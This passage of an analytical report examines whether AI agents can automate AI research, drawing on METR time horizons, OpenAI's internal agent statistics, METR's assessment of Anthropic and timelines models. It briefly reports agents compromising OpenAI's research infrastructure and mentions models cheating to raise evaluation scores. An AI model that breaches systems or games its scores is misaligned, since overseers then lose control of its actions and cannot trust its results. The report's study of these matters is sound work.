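The new doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) falls between the two that METR found on the previous set, which were 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. So there is no clear sign yet of the faster-than-exponential growth that Cotra expected once horizons passed the length at which extra people start to help.

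A modest acceleration would be easy to miss, though, because METR changed the tasks. When it last changed them, in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models were the same.

### How far this is from reliable 80-hour pieces

At the current rate of progress, agents are about a year away from reliably completing the 80-hour pieces of work that Cotra's argument depends on. On METR's curve, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task and an 80% chance of completing an 8-hour task has only a 36% chance of completing an 80-hour one.

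But a company doesn't have to use 80-hour pieces. Take the earlier project of 4,000 hours, with a checker that misses 1% of failures and agents that repeat each piece until the checker accepts it. If attempts are independent, an agent with these horizons would do about equally well with several lengths of piece:

| Length of each piece | Number of pieces | Success per attempt | Whole project right | Total work attempted |
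|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 500 | 80% | 29% | 5,000 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 | 50% | 37% | 7,900 hours |
| 80 hours | 50 | 36% | 41% | 11,100 hours |

If the checker misses 10% of failures instead, the chance of success is below 0.1% in every row. But with an excellent checker, current agents are already good enough at the pieces to have a reasonable chance of success.

The example leaves out pieces that an agent can't do however often it tries. It also assumes the project splits equally well into pieces of any length. Shorter pieces need more planning and more handovers, so they shift the difficulty from the workers to the manager.

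### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR's new judgment tasks resemble some of the work a manager would have to do. In one task, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs.

The press accounts of the results seem to conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's article gives the same two findings, but according to its summary, no model cleared the bar.

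Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than what METR needs for its own work. A design could address a sensible question and still have a flaw that makes the results worthless, such as a score that a model can raise by cheating. If so, the models improved noticeably in a year but produced nothing METR would use.

This result is particularly relevant to splitting up projects because an evaluation is a way to check work. When agents rebuilt existing programs, they could learn the right output from the original. For agents to work on research without such a test, somebody has to design one that rewards real progress. An agent that could do this well would turn some hard-to-check research into easy-to-check tasks, one way Greenblatt thought companies might automate more research.

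In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a set of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Philosophical arguments have no answer to look up, so a model has to judge the reasoning itself. This is similar to judging whether a colleague's explanation of a strange experimental result makes sense.

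Rating philosophical arguments isn't a close match for judging research, however. Researchers can eventually run another experiment, which philosophers usually can't. People who rate arguments also often disagree, so a model's ratings may sometimes be defensible even when they differ from the human ones.

METR also has a task called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 using this task and scores that Anthropic supplied from 212 benchmarks. On an open-ended research task in the June evaluation, Mythos 5 had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It had also occasionally misread subtle instructions in the difficult software tasks. If a manager agent made similarly poor choices about measures and information, the project would pursue the wrong goal even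 if every worker below it completed its piece correctly.

### When to drop a plan

A manager agent's judgment matters most when a plan may be failing. Suppose the manager reviews a hopeless research plan every two weeks. If it has a 10% chance of recognising that the plan is hopeless at each review, its workers will spend an average of 20 weeks on the plan. If the chance is 50%, they will spend an average of four weeks on it.

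The manager could give up on plans more readily, but it would then abandon more good ones. A six-month plan goes through 13 reviews. If the manager wrongly drops a good plan at 5% of reviews, about half of good plans survive all 13. If the error rate is 10%, only about a quarter do. This mistake is easy to make because many research ideas look bad at first due to a bug or a poor choice of settings.

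A quick, accurate test would reduce both errors. In software, the number of failing tests shows whether the last two weeks of work helped. In a project to find a better training method, two weeks of disappointing results could mean that the idea is wrong, the code is wrong, or the idea works only in larger models. The manager has to decide which is most likely before it can specify the next pieces of work.

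Using more agents doesn't necessarily fix this. Voting among copies of a model worked for the Towers of Hanoi because the model's errors were mostly independent. If a company asked a hundred copies to vote on whether to continue, and they all overrated the same kind of idea, they would vote to continue with it. Trying several plans at once is a better use of many agents if each plan can be tested with little time and compute.

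### Claude Mythos 5.2

METR has also tried to judge directly whether particular models could automate AI research. In June it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That ability is close to the threshold in Cotra's argument. METR described the model as roughly in line with the existing trend.

METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Full automation is a much higher standard than completing one project of a few weeks, so it is still an open question whether Mythos 5.2 can complete such a project, which Mythos 5 probably could not.

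METR also found Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks that are easy to check. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and on a test called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. The test is a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

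The speedrun is real AI research, and people have already put a lot of effort into it. Early in the year, Greenblatt's agents had struggled with a research task that was also easy to check and already well optimised. The strong speedrun result suggests that agents have since improved at such work, although the two tasks may be too different to compare directly. The result is weaker evidence about agents' ability to choose research directions, because the contest sets the goal and scores entries by time.

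Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The observations also date from 23 September, before METR finished its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had much more internal information.

Anthropic's own tests found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card, Anthropic's description of a new model's abilities and risks. People had 16 hours to produce a technical report with a model's help. Graders estimated that the reports written with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5.

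The model therefore seemed to save a lot of labour, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only loosely relevant and exaggerated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. It was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at recognising which technical details mattered.

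A manager agent with this weakness might give hundreds of workers small variations on known methods and count each one as a new direction. Agents also rarely produced new ideas in tests by Greenblatt and by Li and colleagues, so the weakness seems to be common, although these tests used different models and fields.

### Work that an employer would accept

Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the institute's overall measure of AI ability.

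Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. So the model that METR considered a substantial step forward on checkable tasks still fell short on ordinary work at a research institute. Employers also judge things that automatic tests rarely measure, such as whether the work answers the question that prompted it.

An all-or-nothing standard can hide progress, because a report that needs ten minutes of corrections fails just as a useless one does, even though it could save an employee most of a day. The result also concerns Epoch AI's work, which differs from training frontier models. It is stronger evidence that someone still has to review and correct agents' work than that agents contribute little.

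The need for review could slow down a project made of many pieces. If an employee has to spend an hour reviewing each of the 500 day-long pieces in the earlier example, the reviews alone take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's time. The project would still need far less than 4,000 hours of human labour, but it would not be fully automated.

### Two readings of the gap

People disagree about what the difference between checkable and open-ended work means for the next few years. One reading is that models' judgment is improving but lags behind their coding. Their designs for evaluations went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, and if that continued, they might soon produce designs that METR would use.

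The gap may instead be growing. Ramez Naam, an author and investor whom Faisal cites, compared forecasts of AI ability with company data on real work and calculated that the gap had roughly tripled since June. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

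The gap may grow because developers can't use reinforcement learning to automatically reward choices whose results take months to appear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Another measure in that analysis, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on the test's set-up, in which models can't use external tools. A program scores this test too, so ease of checking is probably not the whole explanation. Which tasks companies choose to train on may matter just as much. The analysis also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect.

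The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can grow while performance on both improves. Suppose the horizon for checkable tasks doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon for open-ended tasks doubles every seven. After a year, the first is ten times as long and the second is more than three times as long, so the gap, measured as a ratio, has tripled.

The two readings can therefore both be right. Cotra's argument turns mostly on when agents' judgment becomes good enough to manage a project, and this depends on how fast judgment itself improves. Progress in coding could raise the required level of judgment somewhat, because a manager with thousands of fast workers has more results to interpret and can waste more computing power on a bad plan. It could also lower the required level by making it easy to try several plans.

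Nobody has measured how fast AI systems' judgment is improving well enough to predict that date. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and the labels it uses for evaluation designs don't show how much better a design must become before METR would use it. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain hard to establish. He told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

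## Records from inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

AI companies can see how well agents do research that their own staff need done. These tasks are closer to ordinary research than most benchmark tasks, because nobody selected them for being scorable by a program. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published two reports on how its researchers use agents, Google released a comparable figure for one of its models, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal data.

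### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached this goal. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Fortune (2026), the company's next goal is to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions.

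In Cotra's terms, an intern completes pieces of a project, while a researcher also decides what the pieces should be. By those definitions, OpenAI claims to have automated some of the pieces and expects to need another 18 months to automate the work that takes research judgment.

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and one researcher in ten was using more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put top researchers' bills at up to $23,000 a day.

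Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This ratio measures effort, not results, because eight hours spent on a bad idea count as much as eight hours spent solving a problem. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

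Some evidence suggests that the agents' work is useful. Fewer researchers now come to the office hours that several teams set up to help with experiments that had gone wrong, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also ask fewer questions on one of OpenAI's main technical support channels. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had far more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not be the main cause.

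### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the top half of the table below. The horizons in the bottom half come from applying METR's S-shaped curve to those rates, treating every task in a group as if it had the group's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

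| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two- to four-hour tasks finished without help | 23% | 46% |
| Four- to eight-hour tasks finished without help | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but it is a much rougher figure because it extends a curve based on tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Still, the lack of change fits a pattern Greenblatt noticed in software projects, where agents could finish some enormous tasks but failed at certain small ones.

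OpenAI explained in September that it estimates agents' success using an AI classifier that is itself an agent. The classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent assigned to it completed it. OpenAI counts only tasks with a definite outcome that the classifier can find.

The classifier makes mistakes, but they probably don't explain the improvement. If it misjudged one success in ten and one failure in ten, reported success rates of 23% and 46% would mean true rates of 16% and 45%, so the true improvement would be larger than the reported one. Leaving out uncertain outcomes is a bigger problem, because it removes much of the work that requires research judgment. An agent's explanation of a strange experimental result, for example, may have no outcome that anyone can look up.

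Success also depends on the kind of work. EconoTimes reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The researchers and engineers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected monitoring to be relatively easy to automate, and they seem to have been right. The result for inference code is more surprising, since Greenblatt thought fast code with a precise specification was among the easiest work to check. Perhaps OpenAI's researchers give their agents less precise specifications. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents also had trouble finding good ways to speed up code for Nvidia's chips, even though a program scored every attempt.

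### What OpenAI's researchers still do

In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. This makes the claim about the research intern easier to understand. Agents finished only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without help in October, so they presumably need a lot of direction on tasks that would take a researcher several days.

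OpenAI also sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's classification, which divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building and running it, and analysing and communicating the results. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, including notably more technical help and monitoring. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the text they produced.

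That fraction probably understates how much of the planning the agents do, since choosing between ten experiments takes far fewer words than programming one. But OpenAI reports that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Udinmwen quotes the company as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

People also decide when to stop work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, which showed early evidence of critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about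 85% of the freed chips. Safety problems with agents can therefore delay one model without much changing the company's total use of chips.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

OpenAI's agents finish about half of three-hour tasks alone, while the best models have a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside the companies contradicts both METR's trend and the forecasts based on it.

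Naam's estimate of a widening gap, which Faisal reported, compares 80% horizons on real work with those on benchmarks. The real-work figures come from OpenAI's November report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the benchmark figures, Naam estimates METR horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Horizon that Naam compares with real work | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
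|---|---|---|
| Estimated from the ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| The AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Estimated for the best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that its success rates imply. The ratios in the top row then correspond to benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

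The top row is the fairest comparison because it sets a model's real work against the same model's estimated benchmark performance. The bottom row depends on a figure of 26.7 hours, which looks too high because METR's November update implies an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

Using 80% also makes the gap look larger. At 50%, METR's working week is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, a ratio about half the size of Naam's smallest. The difference is still large, and companies have good reasons to care about reliability.

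Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The figures for March and October also suggest a growing gap. OpenAI's implied 80% horizon grew by about a quarter in those seven months, but it would have nearly quadrupled at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

### Whether the two horizons are comparable

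Naam answers several objections in an addendum to the essay, including that the ECI isn't the ideal measure because converting a general score into a time horizon adds error. But METR's own measurements lead to much the same result, since seven to ten hours is 35 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published comparable figures. If Anthropic's agents are much better at real work, figures from OpenAI and Google are a poor guide to how close anyone is to automating research. But a lead for Anthropic can't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse at work than on benchmarks.

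The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. People sometimes ask for things nobody could do, perhaps because a necessary file is missing or the request rests on a mistaken idea. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 20% of real tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't complete more than 80% of them, however short they are.

The next table recalculates OpenAI's October horizons for the possible tasks only, assuming that the same share is impossible at every length.

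| Share of delegated tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

A fairly small share of impossible tasks can therefore badly distort an 80% horizon. But even if the share were 30%, the 50% horizon would still be only a seventh of a working week.

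People may also delegate harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the agents' progress. OpenAI reports that its researchers now hand over more high-level and longer tasks. An invented example, consistent with OpenAI's published rates, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that in March 80% of the three-hour tasks were clear and 20% were vague, and agents finished 28% of the clear ones and 3% of the vague ones, for an overall rate of 23%. Suppose that in October half of the tasks were vague, and agents finished 70% of the clear ones and 22% of the vague ones. The overall rate would be 46%, but with March's mix of tasks it would have been 60%.

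METR's and OpenAI's hours may also refer to different people's work. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced maintainers in its small test. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If the classifier estimates the time one of OpenAI's own researchers would take, 2.2 hours of that person's work could take a newcomer between 11 and 40 hours, and METR counts 40 hours as a working week.

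This could account for most of the gap between the 50% horizons, but probably not the gap between the 80% horizons. The internal 80% horizon would rise from 12 to 16 minutes to between one and five hours, compared with METR's seven to ten hours. Naam is therefore right that a company can't expect its agents to finish a week of a researcher's work on their own, but it doesn't follow that agents are 33 times less capable than METR's measurements suggest.

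The internal figures also suggest a later date for when agents could do the 80-hour pieces in Cotra's argument. If OpenAI's 50% horizon kept doubling every five months from 2.2 hours, it would reach 80 hours around the end of 2028, about nine months after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. Agents could do shorter pieces sooner, but splitting projects into shorter pieces would take more planning, which is the work that OpenAI's agents do least.

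### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

OpenAI's figures are for individual tasks. In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November, METR tried to measure how much faster the whole company's research had become.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

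METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterward.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
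| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The choice of method matters a great deal, since a speedup of 1.1 times would mean that hardly anything had changed.

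METR offers two explanations for the lower result with all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

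Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

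METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. The simplest way to get that figure is to take 80% of the extra 0.9, which is about 0.7, and add it to the original rate of 1.

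Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing research down. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not be sure.

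Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

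Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much of their research AI does, how they use their computing power and how well people oversee agents. It also gives Anthropic's own current figures.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", so it matters whether the speed-up is just below or just above a factor of two. Cotra explains that to meet the threshold, Anthropic's overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

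Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

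In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later wrote in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already met that threshold.

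The benchmark estimate alone can't show whether a company has passed a factor of two, because its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, so a company that waits for certainty will probably act too late.

### Twice the speed with unreliable agents

Cotra infers that if Anthropic's progress has doubled, its researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. She starts from her rule that capability is the product of training compute and better methods.

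Computing power has kept growing at roughly its old rate, so better methods must supply all of the extra progress. If computing power used to provide a third of the growth in capability, methods must now improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If it used to provide half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

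In her simple economic model, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, to four to nine times its original level. Keeping up the faster pace takes even more labour, because the easiest discoveries come first. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving every researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, since ten people rarely do ten times the work of one. Her guess also depends on the economic model. If labour can't replace experiments as well as she assumes, the speed-up would require an even larger gain in labour or have to come partly from something else.

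These figures may be consistent with agents failing at more than half of three-hour tasks. The two sets of figures come from different companies, and Anthropic's agents may be better than OpenAI's. Even at OpenAI's success rates, agents can save a lot of time, because a failed attempt takes little of the researcher's time and may still produce usable work.

Suppose a researcher gives agents ten three-hour tasks, 30 hours of work in total. Writing the instructions and checking the result takes half an hour per task. When an agent fails, the researcher either does the whole task by hand or spends an hour helping the agent finish it.

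| Tasks the agents finish alone | Researcher's time if failed tasks are done by hand | Researcher's time if an hour of help is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 28 hours | 13 hours |
| 46% | 21 hours | 10 hours |

In this example, a little help saves more time than doubling the agents' success rate. An agent that needs one correction has failed to finish without help, but it may have done most of the work. The researcher can also choose which tasks to hand over. A researcher who lets agents watch training runs but writes the inference code personally will do better than the average success rate suggests.

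Doubling the pace of a whole company is still much harder than saving time on ten tasks because, by Amdahl's law, the work that agents don't speed up soon takes most of the time. Kwa uses the same reasoning to estimate researchers' productivity from the amount of code they produce. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code needed as much of that other work as before, even instant coding could only double their output of code. A larger increase would suggest that agents had sped up the other work too.

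The extra code might also be worth less. One person who discussed Kwa's argument said AI lets them test more product ideas at lower cost, but that they find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

METR's estimate also concerns benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. Agents handle these tasks best, and companies can most easily train models on them, so AI may be speeding up this kind of progress more than any other. METR says the link between AECI and real-world abilities is uncertain. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on such tests but much less than twice as fast at choosing research questions.

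### Acceleration without full automation

Agents can double the pace of research by making people faster, even if the agents would achieve little alone. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggested such contributions might come soon.

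Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-times speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI. If the company went back to 2020 AI, its progress would therefore fall to about 59% of the present pace, a loss of 41%. Anthropic has reached AI research parity only if dismissing all its human researchers would slow progress by less than that 41%. This seems unlikely while the most important parts of training still depend on those researchers.

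Cotra's standard for full automation, which allows at most a 25% slowdown, requires much more. Further acceleration wouldn't necessarily bring Anthropic closer to meeting it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If agents did everything except choose the experiments and interpret the results, a company might work several times as fast as before and still nearly stop without the people doing that remaining work.

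## A forecasting model that depends on the argument

If AI systems can split long projects into shorter ones, they could automate AI research years sooner than their time horizons suggest. How much sooner depends on a few numbers that forecasters have to guess. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published its guesses in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Some of the model's numbers come from data, and the project calls the rest intuitive guesses.

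### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The model first predicts an automated coder, an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is like AI research parity, but for coding alone. The original model calculates the date in five steps:

1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need.
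2. The forecaster estimates how long the horizon currently takes to double.
3. A "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how much progress each doubling takes compared with the one before. If the factor is 1, all doublings are equally hard. Below 1, each is easier than the last, and above 1, each is harder.
4. From these numbers, the model calculates how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods.
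5. The model projects how fast effective compute will grow as companies add chips and staff. It includes feedback from partial automation, because agents that do some of the coding help researchers find better methods sooner.

Small changes to these guesses have large effects. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one year. The project also shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

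### Equal and shrinking doublings

Suppose the best 80% horizon is now 8 hours, which is within the range that METR's November results imply, and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. Eight doublings would raise the horizon to 2,048 hours, or about one working year. If they all take equally long, the wait is 29 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait in months is

$$3.6\times\frac{1-0.9^8}{1-0.9}\approx 20.5$$

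The table extends the example to other horizons and adds a case in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 8 hours | Equal doublings | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | 3.3 | 12 months | 11 months | 13 months |
| One working month (167 hours) | 4.4 | 16 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| One person-year | 8.0 | 29 months | 20 months | 41 months |
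| Three person-years | 9.6 | 34 months | 23 months | 53 months |
| 100 person-years | 14.6 | 53 months | 28 months | 109 months |

The shrinking doublings never add up to more than 36 months, so in that column the horizon becomes infinite after three years. The choice of required horizon then matters much less. Raising it from one person-year to 100 adds 24 months if every doubling takes the same time, but only 8 if the doublings shrink.

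Decomposition would affect the factor mainly beyond a certain length. If the strongest version of Cotra's argument is right, doublings stay about equally hard until agents can reliably do 80-hour pieces, and then become very easy. The factor would be near 1 up to that point and close to 0 after it, and every row of the table would show a wait of about 12 months. A constant factor of 0.9 instead spreads the effect across all lengths, making each doubling slightly easier than the last. If Newman is right that larger projects need skills that agents don't learn from smaller ones, the factor could be 1 or more.

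A forecaster can also account for decomposition by lowering the required horizon, since agents that only do pieces of a project don't need a horizon as long as the whole project. Lowering both the horizon and the factor for this reason would count the same argument twice.

Feedback from partial automation could also make doublings faster, so faster doublings alone wouldn't show that long projects split well. If all doublings are equally hard but the pace of research rises by 10% after each one, agents reach a one-year horizon in 21 months, almost exactly as in the shrinking case. With both effects, they reach it in 16 months.

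METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing the growth factor alone could move the predicted date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. One of the model's authors found that a factor of exactly 1 gave 2035 with his own settings. The prediction also depends heavily on the doubling time. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) tried a doubling time of one month, with the other settings unchanged, and the model predicted full automation of AI research in January 2027.

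The alternative model in METR's note has eight parameters instead of 33 and predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. With fewer parameters, it is easier to see what drives the result, but the result still depends on the forecaster's assumptions.

### How long a horizon is long enough

Forecasters have disagreed about whether agents could automate AI research once they can do month-long, easy-to-check software tasks with 80% reliability. In one online discussion, a forecaster gave the end of 2028 as their median date for automating AI research. Another participant, who thought there was a large gap between month-long tasks and full automation, took this to mean that the forecaster considered such tasks roughly enough.

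The first forecaster agreed about the gap, saying that even a one-year horizon at 50% reliability was "very likely not enough". But the forecaster thought horizons might reach about ten years at 50% and three years at 80% by the end of 2028, because staying on course for a month, a year or ten years seemed to take very similar skills and because partial automation would speed up research. So the two disagreed mainly about how quickly horizons would grow after reaching a month.

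Whether a month is enough also depends on how well agents can check their work. A two-year project contains 24 one-month pieces. Suppose agents get a piece right on 80% of attempts, attempts are independent, and agents repeat each piece until a checker accepts it. By the earlier formula, the whole project is right 94% of the time if the checker misses 1% of failures, 55% if it misses 10%, and 6% if it misses half. A one-month horizon could therefore be enough for software with good tests but far too short for research whose results are hard to interpret.

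Newman set a much higher requirement in his autumn 2025 essay for Second Thoughts. AI systems would have to be able to lead projects of 100 person-years before software engineering could be fully automated. He expected full automation in the late 2030s if horizons doubled every seven months and in the early 2030s if they doubled every four months. He thought OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 was inconsistent with the trend unless there was a major breakthrough. Horizons have since grown even faster than in his four-month case, but in the table above, a reliable horizon of 100 person-years is still more than four years away if each doubling takes the same time.

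By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project were unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they added two other ways to estimate the date, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, and gave the most weight to the speed-up.

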